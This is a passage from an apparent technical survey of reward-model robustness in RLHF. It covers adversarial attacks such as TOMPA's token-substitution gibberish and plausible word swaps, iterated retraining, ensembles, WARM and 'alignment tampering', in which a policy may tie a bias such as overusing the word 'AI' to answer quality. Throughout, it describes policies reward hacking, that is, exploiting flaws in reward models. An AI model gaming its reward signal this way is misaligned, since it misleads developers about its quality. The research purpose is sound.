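Adv-RM stops when its own attack no longer succeeds. The attack may fail because the target reward model has become robust, or because it now agrees with the second reward model, even where both are wrong. The attack needs the two models to disagree, and the new labels come from the second model's low scores, so training on them makes the target agree with it more often.

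Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues didn't test whether their trained models also resist standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models against several kinds of edit, penalising any increase in score when an edit corrupts a response, then ran every attack on every model. Each attack edits a rejected response step by step until it outscores the chosen one, up to a maximum of 512 steps. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

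| Reward model trained against | Typos and misplaced words | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Typos and misplaced words | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| A combination of four methods | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

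Training against one attack gave partial protection from the others. Of the single-method models shown, the reward model trained on gradient-guided swaps resisted those swaps best, but plausible word swaps still succeeded against it 97% of the time. Even combining the training methods only slowed that attack. Some of the successful attacks may not show real failures of the reward model, because a plausible word swap could correct the error that made a response worse.

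The search here tried up to 256 edits at each step, and Tamber and colleagues show that a smaller search makes a reward model look more robust than it is. Adv-RM's attacker could likewise be failing because it needs more training steps or a different starting point, rather than because the reward model is robust.

Partial robustness was still useful in RLHF. Policies trained with the combined reward model stayed closer to their starting point than policies trained with the ordinary reward model. A language-model judge also preferred their answers, by 46% to 43% at one KL penalty and 46% to 40% at another. A version with stronger adversarial training predicted ordinary preferences worse than the ordinary reward model did, but its policies were about as good.

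Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found a kind of failure that Adv-RM's attacker would be unlikely to find. That attacker starts as a model that writes normal English, and its attacks mostly remain readable. In their attack, TOMPA, the attacker also writes ordinary text, but a program replaces each token with another using a fixed table before the reward model scores it. The attacker's reward is the score of the resulting gibberish, so over many updates it learns to write tokens whose replacements score well.

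The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. On 100 prompts, GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average. With a random replacement table, the attacker's gibberish scored −18.2 before training and 43.8 after, and all 800 attacks beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With another kind of table, 97.6% did. Random strings of tokens scored −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answers, so the reward model overrates particular patterns that the attacker had to find, not nonsense in general.

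TOMPA avoids Adv-RM's labelling problem because these responses are clearly worse than GPT-5's. The attack doesn't need a second reward model to disagree, so it could also find patterns that fool several reward models at once, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test for transfer. They also didn't try to defend against the attack, but they suggest training on its outputs as future work.

The attack is weaker evidence about what would happen in ordinary RLHF. It uses no KL penalty, and its replacement table leads directly to text that a normal policy would almost never sample, whereas training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. One of the attacks also depended on length. The first 1,792 tokens of its responses scored about 7, far below GPT-5's answers, and adding the last 256 raised the score above 30. A shorter maximum response length would have stopped that attack, though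 an attacker trained under that limit might have found another.

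## Retraining the reward model on fresh policy samples

Developers can find the exploits a policy uses by looking at its own responses, whereas an attacker may find exploits that an ordinary policy would never use. In iterated RLHF, developers periodically pause training, collect new preferences between the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model, and then resume training or start the policy again. The labellers only say which response is better, so nobody has to name the spurious feature.

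### The argument and what it needs

The case for retraining assumes that training moves the policy towards responses unlike those the reward model has seen, that new labels on those responses correct the reward model's errors on them, and that repeating the process closes the gap between the reward model's scores and the quality of the responses.

Suppose that answers get better with length up to 300 words and worse beyond that, and that a reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The line slopes upwards if the training answers all have fewer than 300 words and downwards if they all have more, however many answers there are. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that when a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which responses it trains on. As the policy changes,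 the old fit stops being the best one, and RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

The second premise holds only if labellers can see what is wrong. If the policy has learned to state false claims confidently, and the labellers don't check facts, they will reward the confidence again in their new labels.

The flaw also has to appear in the samples before nearly all responses have it, because the reward model learns nothing about the flaw from a pair in which both responses have it. If a share p of the policy's responses have the flaw, and the two responses in a pair are independent, exactly one of them has it in 2p(1 − p) of pairs. In a round of 1,000 pairs, that gives about 20 useful pairs when 1% of responses have the flaw, 500 when half do, and about 20 when 99% do.

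The number of useful pairs needed depends on how strongly labellers dislike the flaw. If they choose the response without it 75% of the time, about 16 pairs put that preference two standard errors away from an even split, but if they choose it only 55% of the time, it takes about 400. If 1% of responses have the flaw, getting 400 useful pairs means labelling about 20,000.

### Weekly rounds with human labellers

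Iterated RLHF became widely known through *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai, Andy Jones and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of training data in that range. So they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies from the result.

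The team tested whether fresh samples help for reasons other than adding more data. They trained two policies with identical settings except for the reward model's training data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly between responses from early models. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly between that source, responses chosen by best-of-N, and responses from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

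Choosing the better response gets harder as the policy improves. A reward model trained on all the data chose correctly in 74% of test pairs from the early models, 70% of those from best-of-N and 67% of those from the RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that good responses are harder to tell apart. Even after retraining, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies didn't match the reward models' predictions.

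RLHF also makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves less to compare. The team partly addressed this by collecting data from several snapshots of the policy at once. Pairing a response from an earlier snapshot with one from a later snapshot also makes the two more likely to differ in a flaw that only the later snapshot has.

The question labellers are asked also matters. Earlier in the project, many policies responded to any remotely sensitive message with exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses in the harmlessness data, so the data never showed what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request would look like beyond the first turn of a conversation. More comparisons of this kind would not have helped much, since a flat refusal already counted as harmless.

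Meta used a similar cycle for Llama 2 in 2023. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies typically ran a round each week. Meta began with 1.5 million comparisons from open datasets and kept them in the training mixture throughout.

More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and September 2025. In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. This shows that the cycle can run for many rounds in a commercial product, but higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher quality, since a flattering chatbot might also increase it.

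To guard against shortcuts, Nie and colleagues also filtered out pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emoji. They asked annotators which response was more engaging, and also whether a response followed a template that recurs across responses or conversations. Ordinary preference labels can easily miss such templates, because an annotator who sees a phrase once has no reason to object to it, even if the policy uses it in every conversation.

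### Four rounds with a gold model

None of these projects shows which parts of the procedure matter. Wolf and colleagues examined this in 2025 with the gold-reward design, using instructions from AlpacaFarm, a set of tasks for simulating RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The gold model, which supplied the labels, had 7 billion.

In each round, the latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the better one. A new reward model starts from the same base model each time and trains on the labels for five passes. The policy then trains with PPO for 6,000 steps. The team ran four rounds with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and evaluated the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions.

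The procedure leaves three choices open:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | the newest round only; all rounds together; an equal sample from each round, with the total held at one round's size |
| Reward | the newest reward model; the mean of all rounds' scores; the lowest of those scores; one reward model with the average of all rounds' weights |
| Policy's starting point | the supervised model from before any RLHF; the last round's policy; a point between the last round's starting weights and final weights |

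The KL penalty coefficient β was only 0.0001, compared with 0.05 in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Policies moved more than 200 nats from the supervised model, so the reward models were under far more optimization pressure than in the best-of-N comparisons used to test many of the other methods.

### Keeping all the comparisons

To compare ways of handling data, the team restarted the policy from the supervised model each round and used only the newest reward model. Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, with the clearest lead between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling equally from each round came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest round. This ranking already held in the second round. Requiring the sample to include every instruction exactly once made little difference.

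All three options did much better than a single round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero for the first-round policy but stayed above zero for the fourth-round policies.

Two of the options also separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data. With equal sampling or the newest round alone, the fourth reward model trains on the same number of comparisons as the first, so its advantage must come from which responses the gold model compared. The result for the newest round alone is less certain because it had only four seeds. These results and Bai and colleagues' test with equal-sized datasets, which used policies with 52 billion parameters, are together good evidence for the second premise.

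The lead from keeping every round's comparisons is harder to interpret, because by the fourth round that reward model trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so any extra data might have helped a great deal at this scale. Testing a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of responses from the supervised model alone would have shown how much of the lead depends on fresh responses.

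Keeping the old comparisons requires more training but no extra labels. With 1,000 new comparisons in each of four rounds, the reward models train on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000 comparisons, or 10,000 in total instead of 4,000. Labels usually cost more than training a reward model on them, so a developer has little reason to discard any.

### Averaging the reward models from successive rounds

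Combining the reward models could preserve what they learned in earlier rounds while using fewer resources. With the small reward models, all the options did about equally well up to a KL divergence of 50 nats. Neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights clearly beat using the newest reward model alone, and the two methods differed from each other only at moderate KL divergences. None of these approaches matched the result of keeping all the data.

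Wolf and colleagues point out that their reward models were trained on responses from different policies, unlike the runs in WARM, which shared their data. This difference could explain the disappointing result. Suppose the policy picks up a new flaw in the third round, so only the fourth reward model has seen it. Averaging the four models' scores keeps a quarter of that model's correction, but in the simplified theory of weight averaging, averaging their weights would keep only a sixteenth. That theory scales each feature by the square of the share of runs that learned it. Weight averaging suits patterns that most runs should share, and here the most valuable information may come from a single run.

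Taking the lowest score avoids this dilution, since a single reward model's low score sets the combined score. With the 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the lowest score and taking the mean both improved substantially, and by the fourth round their results were close to those from keeping all the data. The mean's improvement suggests that better individual reward models matter too.

### Where the policy starts again

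Restarting from the supervised model was the safest option, and no alternative gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence. Restarting removes whatever the policy learned from the previous reward model's mistakes, but it also discards real progress, which the policy has to relearn in every round. Wolf and colleagues note that this limits how much further optimisation can improve the policy.

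Continuing training from the last policy gave the worst results. The policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. The team attributes this to a loss of variety after prolonged training. The earlier calculation is consistent with this explanation. If nearly all responses share a flaw, hardly any new pairs help the reward model learn to penalise it, and the policy rarely produces a response without the flaw that could be reinforced.

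The compromise is to start from a weighted average of the last round's starting and final weights:

new start = (1 − η) · old start + η · final policy

With η = 0.25, the policy keeps a quarter of the last round's change in weights. Results improved steadily from round to round, and a larger reward model helped, but this approach couldn't recover runs that had over-optimised badly. The KL penalty here also measures distance from the new starting point, so it no longer pulls the policy back towards the supervised model. A developer who wants to keep progress between rounds should therefore stop each round before the gold score falls, which requires some measure of quality other than the reward model.

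### Whether repetition closes the gap

The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed every round when all data was kept and the policy was restarted each time. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every option.

Average scores understate the remaining disagreement between the two models. Wolf and colleagues also rescaled the models' scores and compared their full distributions using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In all four rounds, the distributions first moved closer together, then apart again as the policy changed further. They separated fastest in the first round. Each new reward model is reliable on responses similar to those it trained on, but a policy this lightly constrained eventually produces responses unlike them.

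More rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to remove the reward model's remaining errors. An appendix discusses a "performatively stable" reward model, one that would not change if developers trained a policy on it and then retrained it on that policy's responses. Under a known theorem, repeated retraining converges to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the responses. With PPO, a small change in reward can produce a very different policy, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even a stable reward model could be wrong, because retraining will never remove a preference for flattery if the labellers never object to it.

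The gold-reward design can't test that last problem, because its labeller detects every flaw that counts. The models are also small, and the policy is larger than the reward models, so the exact ranking of the options may not carry over to current systems. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds even with a perfect labeller, though each round used only 1,000 comparisons.

### Reward models that work for only one policy

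A reward model may look better than it is when judged by the policy trained alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this by freezing the reward model after this joint training and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. A program compared short clips of its movement according to the true reward, mainly forward speed. The reward model received a total of 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds. The team kept this number fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each reward model.

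More training between rounds made the original policy better but the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, the original policy soon ran well, so most comparisons were between clips of good running. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to those clips and was a poor training signal for a new policy, which starts by moving at random. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered bad, mediocre and good movement more evenly.

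This supports short rounds, and it shows that keeping old data isn't enough if there is too little of it. Here every comparison stayed in the reward model's training data, but at 40 per round, only a few dozen may have come from the clumsy stage. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, a quarter of the final data came from the supervised model. Each round's policy also started from that model, which is a mild version of this test, and the reward models passed it.

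A second task replaced the robot with a simple agent that earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policy rarely visited the other room, so the reward model could assign that room's squares almost any value, sometimes a very high one. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the mean of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging helped because the false high values differed between reward models.

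These environments are far simpler than language, and lengthening the rounds did no such damage in another small grid world the team tried. A new language policy also starts from a trained model rather than random behaviour. Still, the result is a reason to be careful when reusing a reward model from someone else's final round. It also fits Malik and colleagues' finding that policies did worse when their base model differed from the reward model's.

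### When the policy ties a bias to quality

Fresh samples have a further weakness because the policy generates the responses that labellers compare. Suppose its responses are more carefully reasoned when they recommend a certain brand. Labellers who care only about accuracy will tend to choose the responses that mention the brand. If they do so in 80% of the pairs where only one response mentions it, a reward model that can't detect the better reasoning will lower its loss by giving responses that mention the brand a bonus of log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4 points. Training the policy on this reward then makes mentions of the brand more common, until both responses in nearly every pair mention it and new labels can no longer correct the bonus.

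This correlation can arise by accident, or a policy could create it, which is the concern behind experiments on "alignment tampering". More rounds of retraining don't help, because every label is a correct judgement of quality. The developer would have to remove the correlation, for instance by having another model write some of the responses or by editing the brand out of the good ones.

### Updating the reward model during training

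If shorter rounds are better, it may be best to update the reward model continually. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared several update schedules using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and reward models of about the same size. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the labellers.

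- The offline schedule collects all comparisons from the starting policy, then trains the reward model and the policy once.
- The periodic schedule collects 25,600 comparisons at a time from the latest policy. It then retrains both models from their starting points on all the data so far, which is the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.
- The online schedule updates both models after every 64 comparisons, without starting again.

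With the same number of labels, both schedules that used fresh samples did much better than the offline one. A version of the online schedule that also selected which pairs to label did best. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and 100 small output networks on the reward model predicted the winner of each pair. The simulated labeller then judged the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline training with 200,000. The team's forecast of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

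Updating the reward model frequently was not enough to prevent collapse. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse. They fixed this by changing how the policy is trained rather than changing the reward model. An ordinary update makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the other less likely by matching amounts. The new rule adds a small constant that favours both responses. This stopped the decline, so stale reward models were probably not the only cause.

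Choosing pairs by disagreement has the same limitation as Adv-RM, because the labeller will rarely see a mistake that all 100 output networks share. The simulator also both supplied the labels and judged the results, as PaLM-L did in the WARM experiments.

Other teams have tried to update the reward model without new human labels. *Cooper* depends on an outside language model to do this, while *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the reward model's own scores. Its method, SAVE, adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. SAVE labels responses that score well above this prediction as good and those well below it as bad, and ignores close cases. It then trains the reward model to push the two groups' scores further apart.

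The table shows average accuracy over six reward-model benchmarks, for two policies that supplied the responses:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B policy | Qwen3-4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Trained on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

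The gains are small, and with the weaker policy SAVE beats extra training on fixed data by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues say the simpler method in the third row fails because the highest- and lowest-scoring responses may be equally correct, in which case training widens the gap between their scores based on superficial differences.

SAVE's filter reduces this risk but can't remove it. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, they will tend to be placed in the good group, and the update will strengthen the error. Accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style bias, rose from 80.0% to 82.3% with the stronger policy, so the updates didn't make that bias worse overall. But the argument for retraining relies on the reward model's errors being identified, and nothing in SAVE's procedure does this.

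Wang and colleagues also ran the kind of test that McKinney's team recommends, using the final reward model to train a fresh copy of the stronger policy. This copy reached a length-controlled win rate of 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.3% for the policy trained alongside the reward model and 51.7% for one trained with the original reward model. The final reward model was therefore useful beyond the policy it was trained alongside, although the fresh copy had the same starting point as that policy.

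Two other methods adapt the scoring to the policy at every step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model the policy's internal activations along with the text. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it reached 52.0% with the stronger policy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write critiques and a second model to score them. Before each round of scoring, it updates the second model on part of the data so its scores stay accurate as the critiques change.

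### The cost of new labels

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls iterated RLHF effective but expensive and time-consuming. The computing time can be modest. The four rounds by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours per run on one GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold model to score the results. Human labeling can take much longer. If we assume three minutes per comparison, 15,000 comparisons would take 750 hours, or a week's work for 19 people. At the same rate, the 20,000 labels used by Asghari and colleagues would take 1,000 hours, and the 200,000 for offline training would take 10,000 hours.

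Each useful label probably takes more work to collect with every round. Better responses take longer to read and are harder to rank, and new flaws may be too subtle for a hurried labeller to notice. With online updates, training also has to wait while people judge each batch of 64 pairs.

Using a language model to label responses removes most of the delay. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes OAIF, which asks a language model to judge responses as the policy produces them. Crome scored higher on RewardBench than Gemini, which wrote the rewrites in its training data, so Wang and colleagues' objection that a reward model trained on another model's labels can't become better than its teacher is too strict as a general rule. Bias in the labelling model is a greater danger, because in each round the policy can exploit that bias again, and the new labels will favour the responses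 that do.

A developer could use a language model for most labels and have people check a random sample. With 400 pairs a round, the standard error of the rate at which people agree with the model would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a general decline in agreement. But if only 1% of responses had a new flaw, only about eight of the 400 pairs would include one. People would therefore also need to examine the responses whose scores had risen most since the last round.

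## How the methods fare in tests by other researchers

Most of the experiments so far come from the teams that proposed the methods. Other researchers have since used WARM and RRM as baselines for their own methods, and one team tested WARM, RRM and iterated RLHF on preference data in which a bias correlates with quality. These tests don't all measure the same thing, because researchers use "more robust" in several senses.

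### Four meanings of "more robust"

Researchers may call a reward model more robust if it does any of the following:

- ranks more fixed pairs correctly, as in RewardBench
- loses less accuracy when someone rewrites the responses, as in reWordBench
- gives high scores to fewer of the bad responses that an attacker finds
- lets a policy train for longer before the gold reward, or another measure of quality, starts to fall.

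Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on another. Adv-RM barely changed RewardBench accuracy but allowed much longer policy training. The reWordBench penalty reduced the fall in accuracy on safety items, but accuracy on the edited items was still lower than with ordinary training. Tamber and colleagues' combined training hardly reduced the success of plausible word swaps but produced slightly better policies.

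Training a policy against a reward model is the most direct test of exploitation, because it searches for responses that the reward model overrates. Tests with fixed pairs of responses or planned edits don't include this search. Adversarial attacks do, but they may find gibberish that no ordinary policy would write.

However, the length of training before quality falls can mislead on its own. If a reward model gives the policy little useful guidance, quality may take longer to fall just because the policy has changed little. A good test therefore also needs to measure the peak quality, and preferably the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

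### RRM beside ensembles and PURM

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy, training length and peak quality for the same set of reward models. The paper's own method, PURM, gives each response a mean score and a standard deviation. During policy training, it subtracts a penalty from the mean. The penalty is larger when the response's score distribution overlaps more with those of other recent responses.

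The reward models used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four public preference datasets. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B policies with PPO and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policies' answers with GPT-4o's. Before this training, the policy won 14.6% of its comparisons with GPT-4o.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Steps to peak win rate | Peak win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 640 | 49.1% |
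| RRM | 82.5% | 576 | 49.2% |
| Mean of five models | 84.8% | 896 | 47.0% |
| Lowest score of five models | 82.4% | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean of five minus a variance penalty | 84.0% | 896 | 47.8% |
| BRME (one model with several output layers) | 81.4% | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 84.2% | 960 | 54.7% |

The mean of five models was the most accurate. Its policy took 40% more training to peak than the ordinary reward model's, but the peak was lower. The policy trained with BRME also peaked later, but its highest win rate was more than eight points below that of the ordinary model's policy. A developer who keeps the best checkpoint would therefore do better with the ordinary reward model than with either alternative.

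RRM made almost no difference to the peak, which came 64 steps earlier than with the ordinary model. All the step counts in the table are multiples of 64, so the gap is probably one checkpoint. This suggests that RRM was unhelpful in this setting rather than harmful.

RRM gained 8.0 points in the Safety category and lost 7.8 in Reasoning. Both changes are in the same direction as the RRM paper's results for its 9-billion-parameter model, and in the opposite direction from those of Lu and colleagues. RRM gained only 0.9 points on Chat Hard, where it had beaten an ordinary model in every earlier comparison. Its average loss on those pairs was 1.43, compared with 1.04 for the ordinary model. Since the two models made about as many mistakes, some of RRM's must have involved much larger score gaps. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of a mistake, although a policy can gain more from a larger one.

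PURM's lead depends on the strength of its penalty. Without the penalty, PURM performed about as well as the ordinary model, and with a penalty five times as strong as the chosen one, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues tried several strengths for PURM but took the ensemble's variance penalty from earlier work, so some of PURM's lead may come from tuning.

### WARM as a baseline for a penalty on the policy

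Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look for signs of reward hacking inside the policy and do not change the reward model. A layer's energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of its inputs minus the same sum for its outputs. The researchers found that energy loss in the final layer grew during reinforcement learning, and grew most on responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward when the final layer's energy loss moves away from its value in the starting model.

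They compared EPPO with WARM, which averaged six reward models, and with ensembles of five. Two other baselines were *ODIN*, which targets only length, and InfoRM, which trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what predicts preference and drop other information about the response. The policies were versions of Llama3-8B, and GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives EPPO's wins and losses as percentages of all comparisons; the rest were ties.

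| EPPO's opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 |
| Ordinary reward model with a KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 |
| Mean of five | 64–9 | 66–11 | 57–16 |
| Lowest score of five | 48–15 | 63–13 | 45–23 |
| Mean of five minus a variance penalty | 59–10 | 64–12 | 49–21 |
| WARM | 56–11 | 57–15 | 53–19 |
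| ODIN | 61–11 | 44–22 | 56–16 |
| InfoRM | 40–21 | 48–20 | 39–25 |

EPPO beat every opponent. The team did not compare the baselines with one another, so these results can rank them only indirectly, by how well each did against EPPO. By that measure, WARM did better than the mean ensemble on all three sets of prompts and on Reddit summaries, where EPPO beat WARM by 43% to 23% and the mean ensemble by 52% to 20%.

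These results help show how WARM compares with larger ensembles, since its own experiments trained policies only against ensembles of two. WARM with six models still seems at least as good as taking the mean score of five. Taking the lowest score did better than WARM on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm prompts, but worse on harmlessness prompts and summaries.

PPO with a single ordinary reward model and a KL penalty did about as well as WARM on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm prompts, and better on harmlessness prompts. WARM did better on summaries, the task for which its inventors developed it. The paper lists PPO with a KL penalty as a separate baseline, so the team apparently trained the WARM policy without a penalty. Ramé and colleagues found that WARM needs a weaker penalty than a single model, but this doesn't imply that it works best without one.

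Miao and colleagues looked for remaining reward hacking by plotting responses in InfoRM's internal representation, where hacked responses tend to appear as outliers. WARM and the ensembles produced fewer outliers than the ordinary reward model, but some remained.

The amount of tuning also varied. The team tried eight values for EPPO's penalty and five for the KL coefficient, choosing those that gave the best results. For WARM, the description of the baselines gives only the number of models averaged. InfoRM was the strongest baseline on two of the three sets of prompts, and five of the paper's six authors had also developed InfoRM, so they knew how to get good results from it.

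Combining methods also helped. On helpfulness prompts, a policy trained with both EPPO and InfoRM beat one trained with InfoRM alone by 46% to 17%. Without InfoRM, EPPO's margin was narrower, at 40% to 21%.

### When better answers carry a bias

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested WARM, RRM, InfoRM and iterated RLHF on data from a policy whose better answers tended to contain a bias, as in the earlier brand example. In the main experiment, the bias was overuse of the word "AI".

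GPT-4.1 labelled the pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team also created 1,000 pairs of similar responses, one with the word and one without it, to test each reward model directly. They then trained policies with PPO, starting from a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B that used the word in 19.4% of its responses.

| Reward model | Prefers the version with "AI" in matched pairs | Highest share of biased responses under PPO |
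|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | about 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | about 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

WARM, InfoRM and RRM, the three alternatives to the ordinary reward model, all scored biased responses higher on average. Bias increased during reinforcement learning with each of them, but much faster with WARM than with the other two.

WARM's result on the matched pairs fits the theory that weight averaging keeps a feature that every run learns. The word added a similar bonus to both models' mean scores, 0.64 points for WARM and 0.61 for the ordinary model. But WARM's scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, compared with 1.68 for the ordinary model, so the bonus decided more of the pairs because there was less other variation to outweigh it.

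RRM weakened the link between the word and the label but did not remove it. In the original data, when only one response contained the word, it was the chosen one 99.7% of the time. In RRM's augmented data, this fell to about 72%, excluding ties, so the reward model could still lower its loss by giving responses with the word a small bonus.

InfoRM gave the biased version the higher score more often than RRM did, but the policy trained with InfoRM was less biased. A test on fixed pairs and a training run can therefore rank two reward models in opposite orders, even for a single known bias.

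The policies trained with InfoRM and RRM also improved less. Their win rates against the starting policy reached 64% and 70%, while WARM's exceeded 90%. They may have been less biased partly because they had learned less overall. Comparing the policies at equal win rates would help to show how much the methods themselves reduced bias.

In this case, unusually, the matched pairs are better evidence about the reward models than the training runs are. This policy's good answers are mostly biased, so even a reward model that scored only quality would make bias more common at first. Hahm and colleagues showed this with four public reward models that had not seen the biased data. These models preferred the version with "AI" in only 13% to 30% of the matched pairs, but best-of-N sampling with them still selected biased responses more often as N grew.

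A better test of the remedies would use a policy without this link between bias and quality. The team ran such a test with ordinary reward models trained on the biased data. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of biased responses had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% for another. Repeating the test with WARM, RRM and InfoRM would show how much bias each reward model adds by itself.

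For iterated RLHF, the team kept all earlier comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, then more slowly in the fourth. In the fifth round, bias grew much less, but the win rate also grew much less.

The new labels almost never contradicted the bias. An unbiased response beat a biased one in about six of the 5,120 pairs in the first round, and in about six of the 15,360 pairs in the fifth. Over the same rounds, the share of pairs in which both responses were biased rose from 3% to 65%. Those pairs can help the reward model learn about quality but not about the word, so they weakened the original link. Further rounds can therefore reduce a bias of this kind even when every label is a correct judgement of quality, though here the policy's quality also improved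 more slowly.

### Shortcuts that remain in public reward models

In June 2026, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which tests for flaws that are harder to see than a repeated word. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one, and 784 of them concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs are general and come from an existing benchmark.

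The team tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Overall, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the held-out pairs, but the results varied greatly with the type of flaw. The averages in the table give each reward model equal weight.

| Flaw in the worse response | Average accuracy | Range over the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Removes justified hedges from a legal answer | 60% | 21–77% |
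| Leaves out one element of a legal test | 62% | 46–79% |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 67% | 45–90% |
| Cites made-up sources | 77% | 34–98% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 97% | 87–100% |

Liu and colleagues call accuracy of 30% or less a severe failure. The only result that low came from the 3-billion-parameter GRM-Llama-3.2, which chose the properly hedged answer 21% of the time. The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model chose answers with invented case law about two thirds of the time. Five of the eight models scored below 50% on at least one type of flaw, but most of these scores were above 40% and could be due to chance, since each type had only 46 to 134 test pairs.

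The failures on hedging are consistent with the preference for confident wording that Fein and colleagues found. Length can't explain these failures, because the flawed legal answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones. Larger models did not reliably do better, since the 20-billion-parameter model had a lower overall accuracy than two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### Editing the reward head

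HARVE, the team's remedy, changes only the last step of the reward model. The score is the product of an internal vector h, which represents the prompt and response, and a fixed vector w, called the reward head. For each type of flaw, HARVE takes the training pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed response and averages the change in h from the good response to the flawed one. This gives one direction per type. The edit is

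w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions. With α = 1, the edited model ignores movement within that space. The team chose values of 1.10 to 2.50, which reverse the sign of this part of w, so the combination of features that used to earn a bonus now incurs a penalty.

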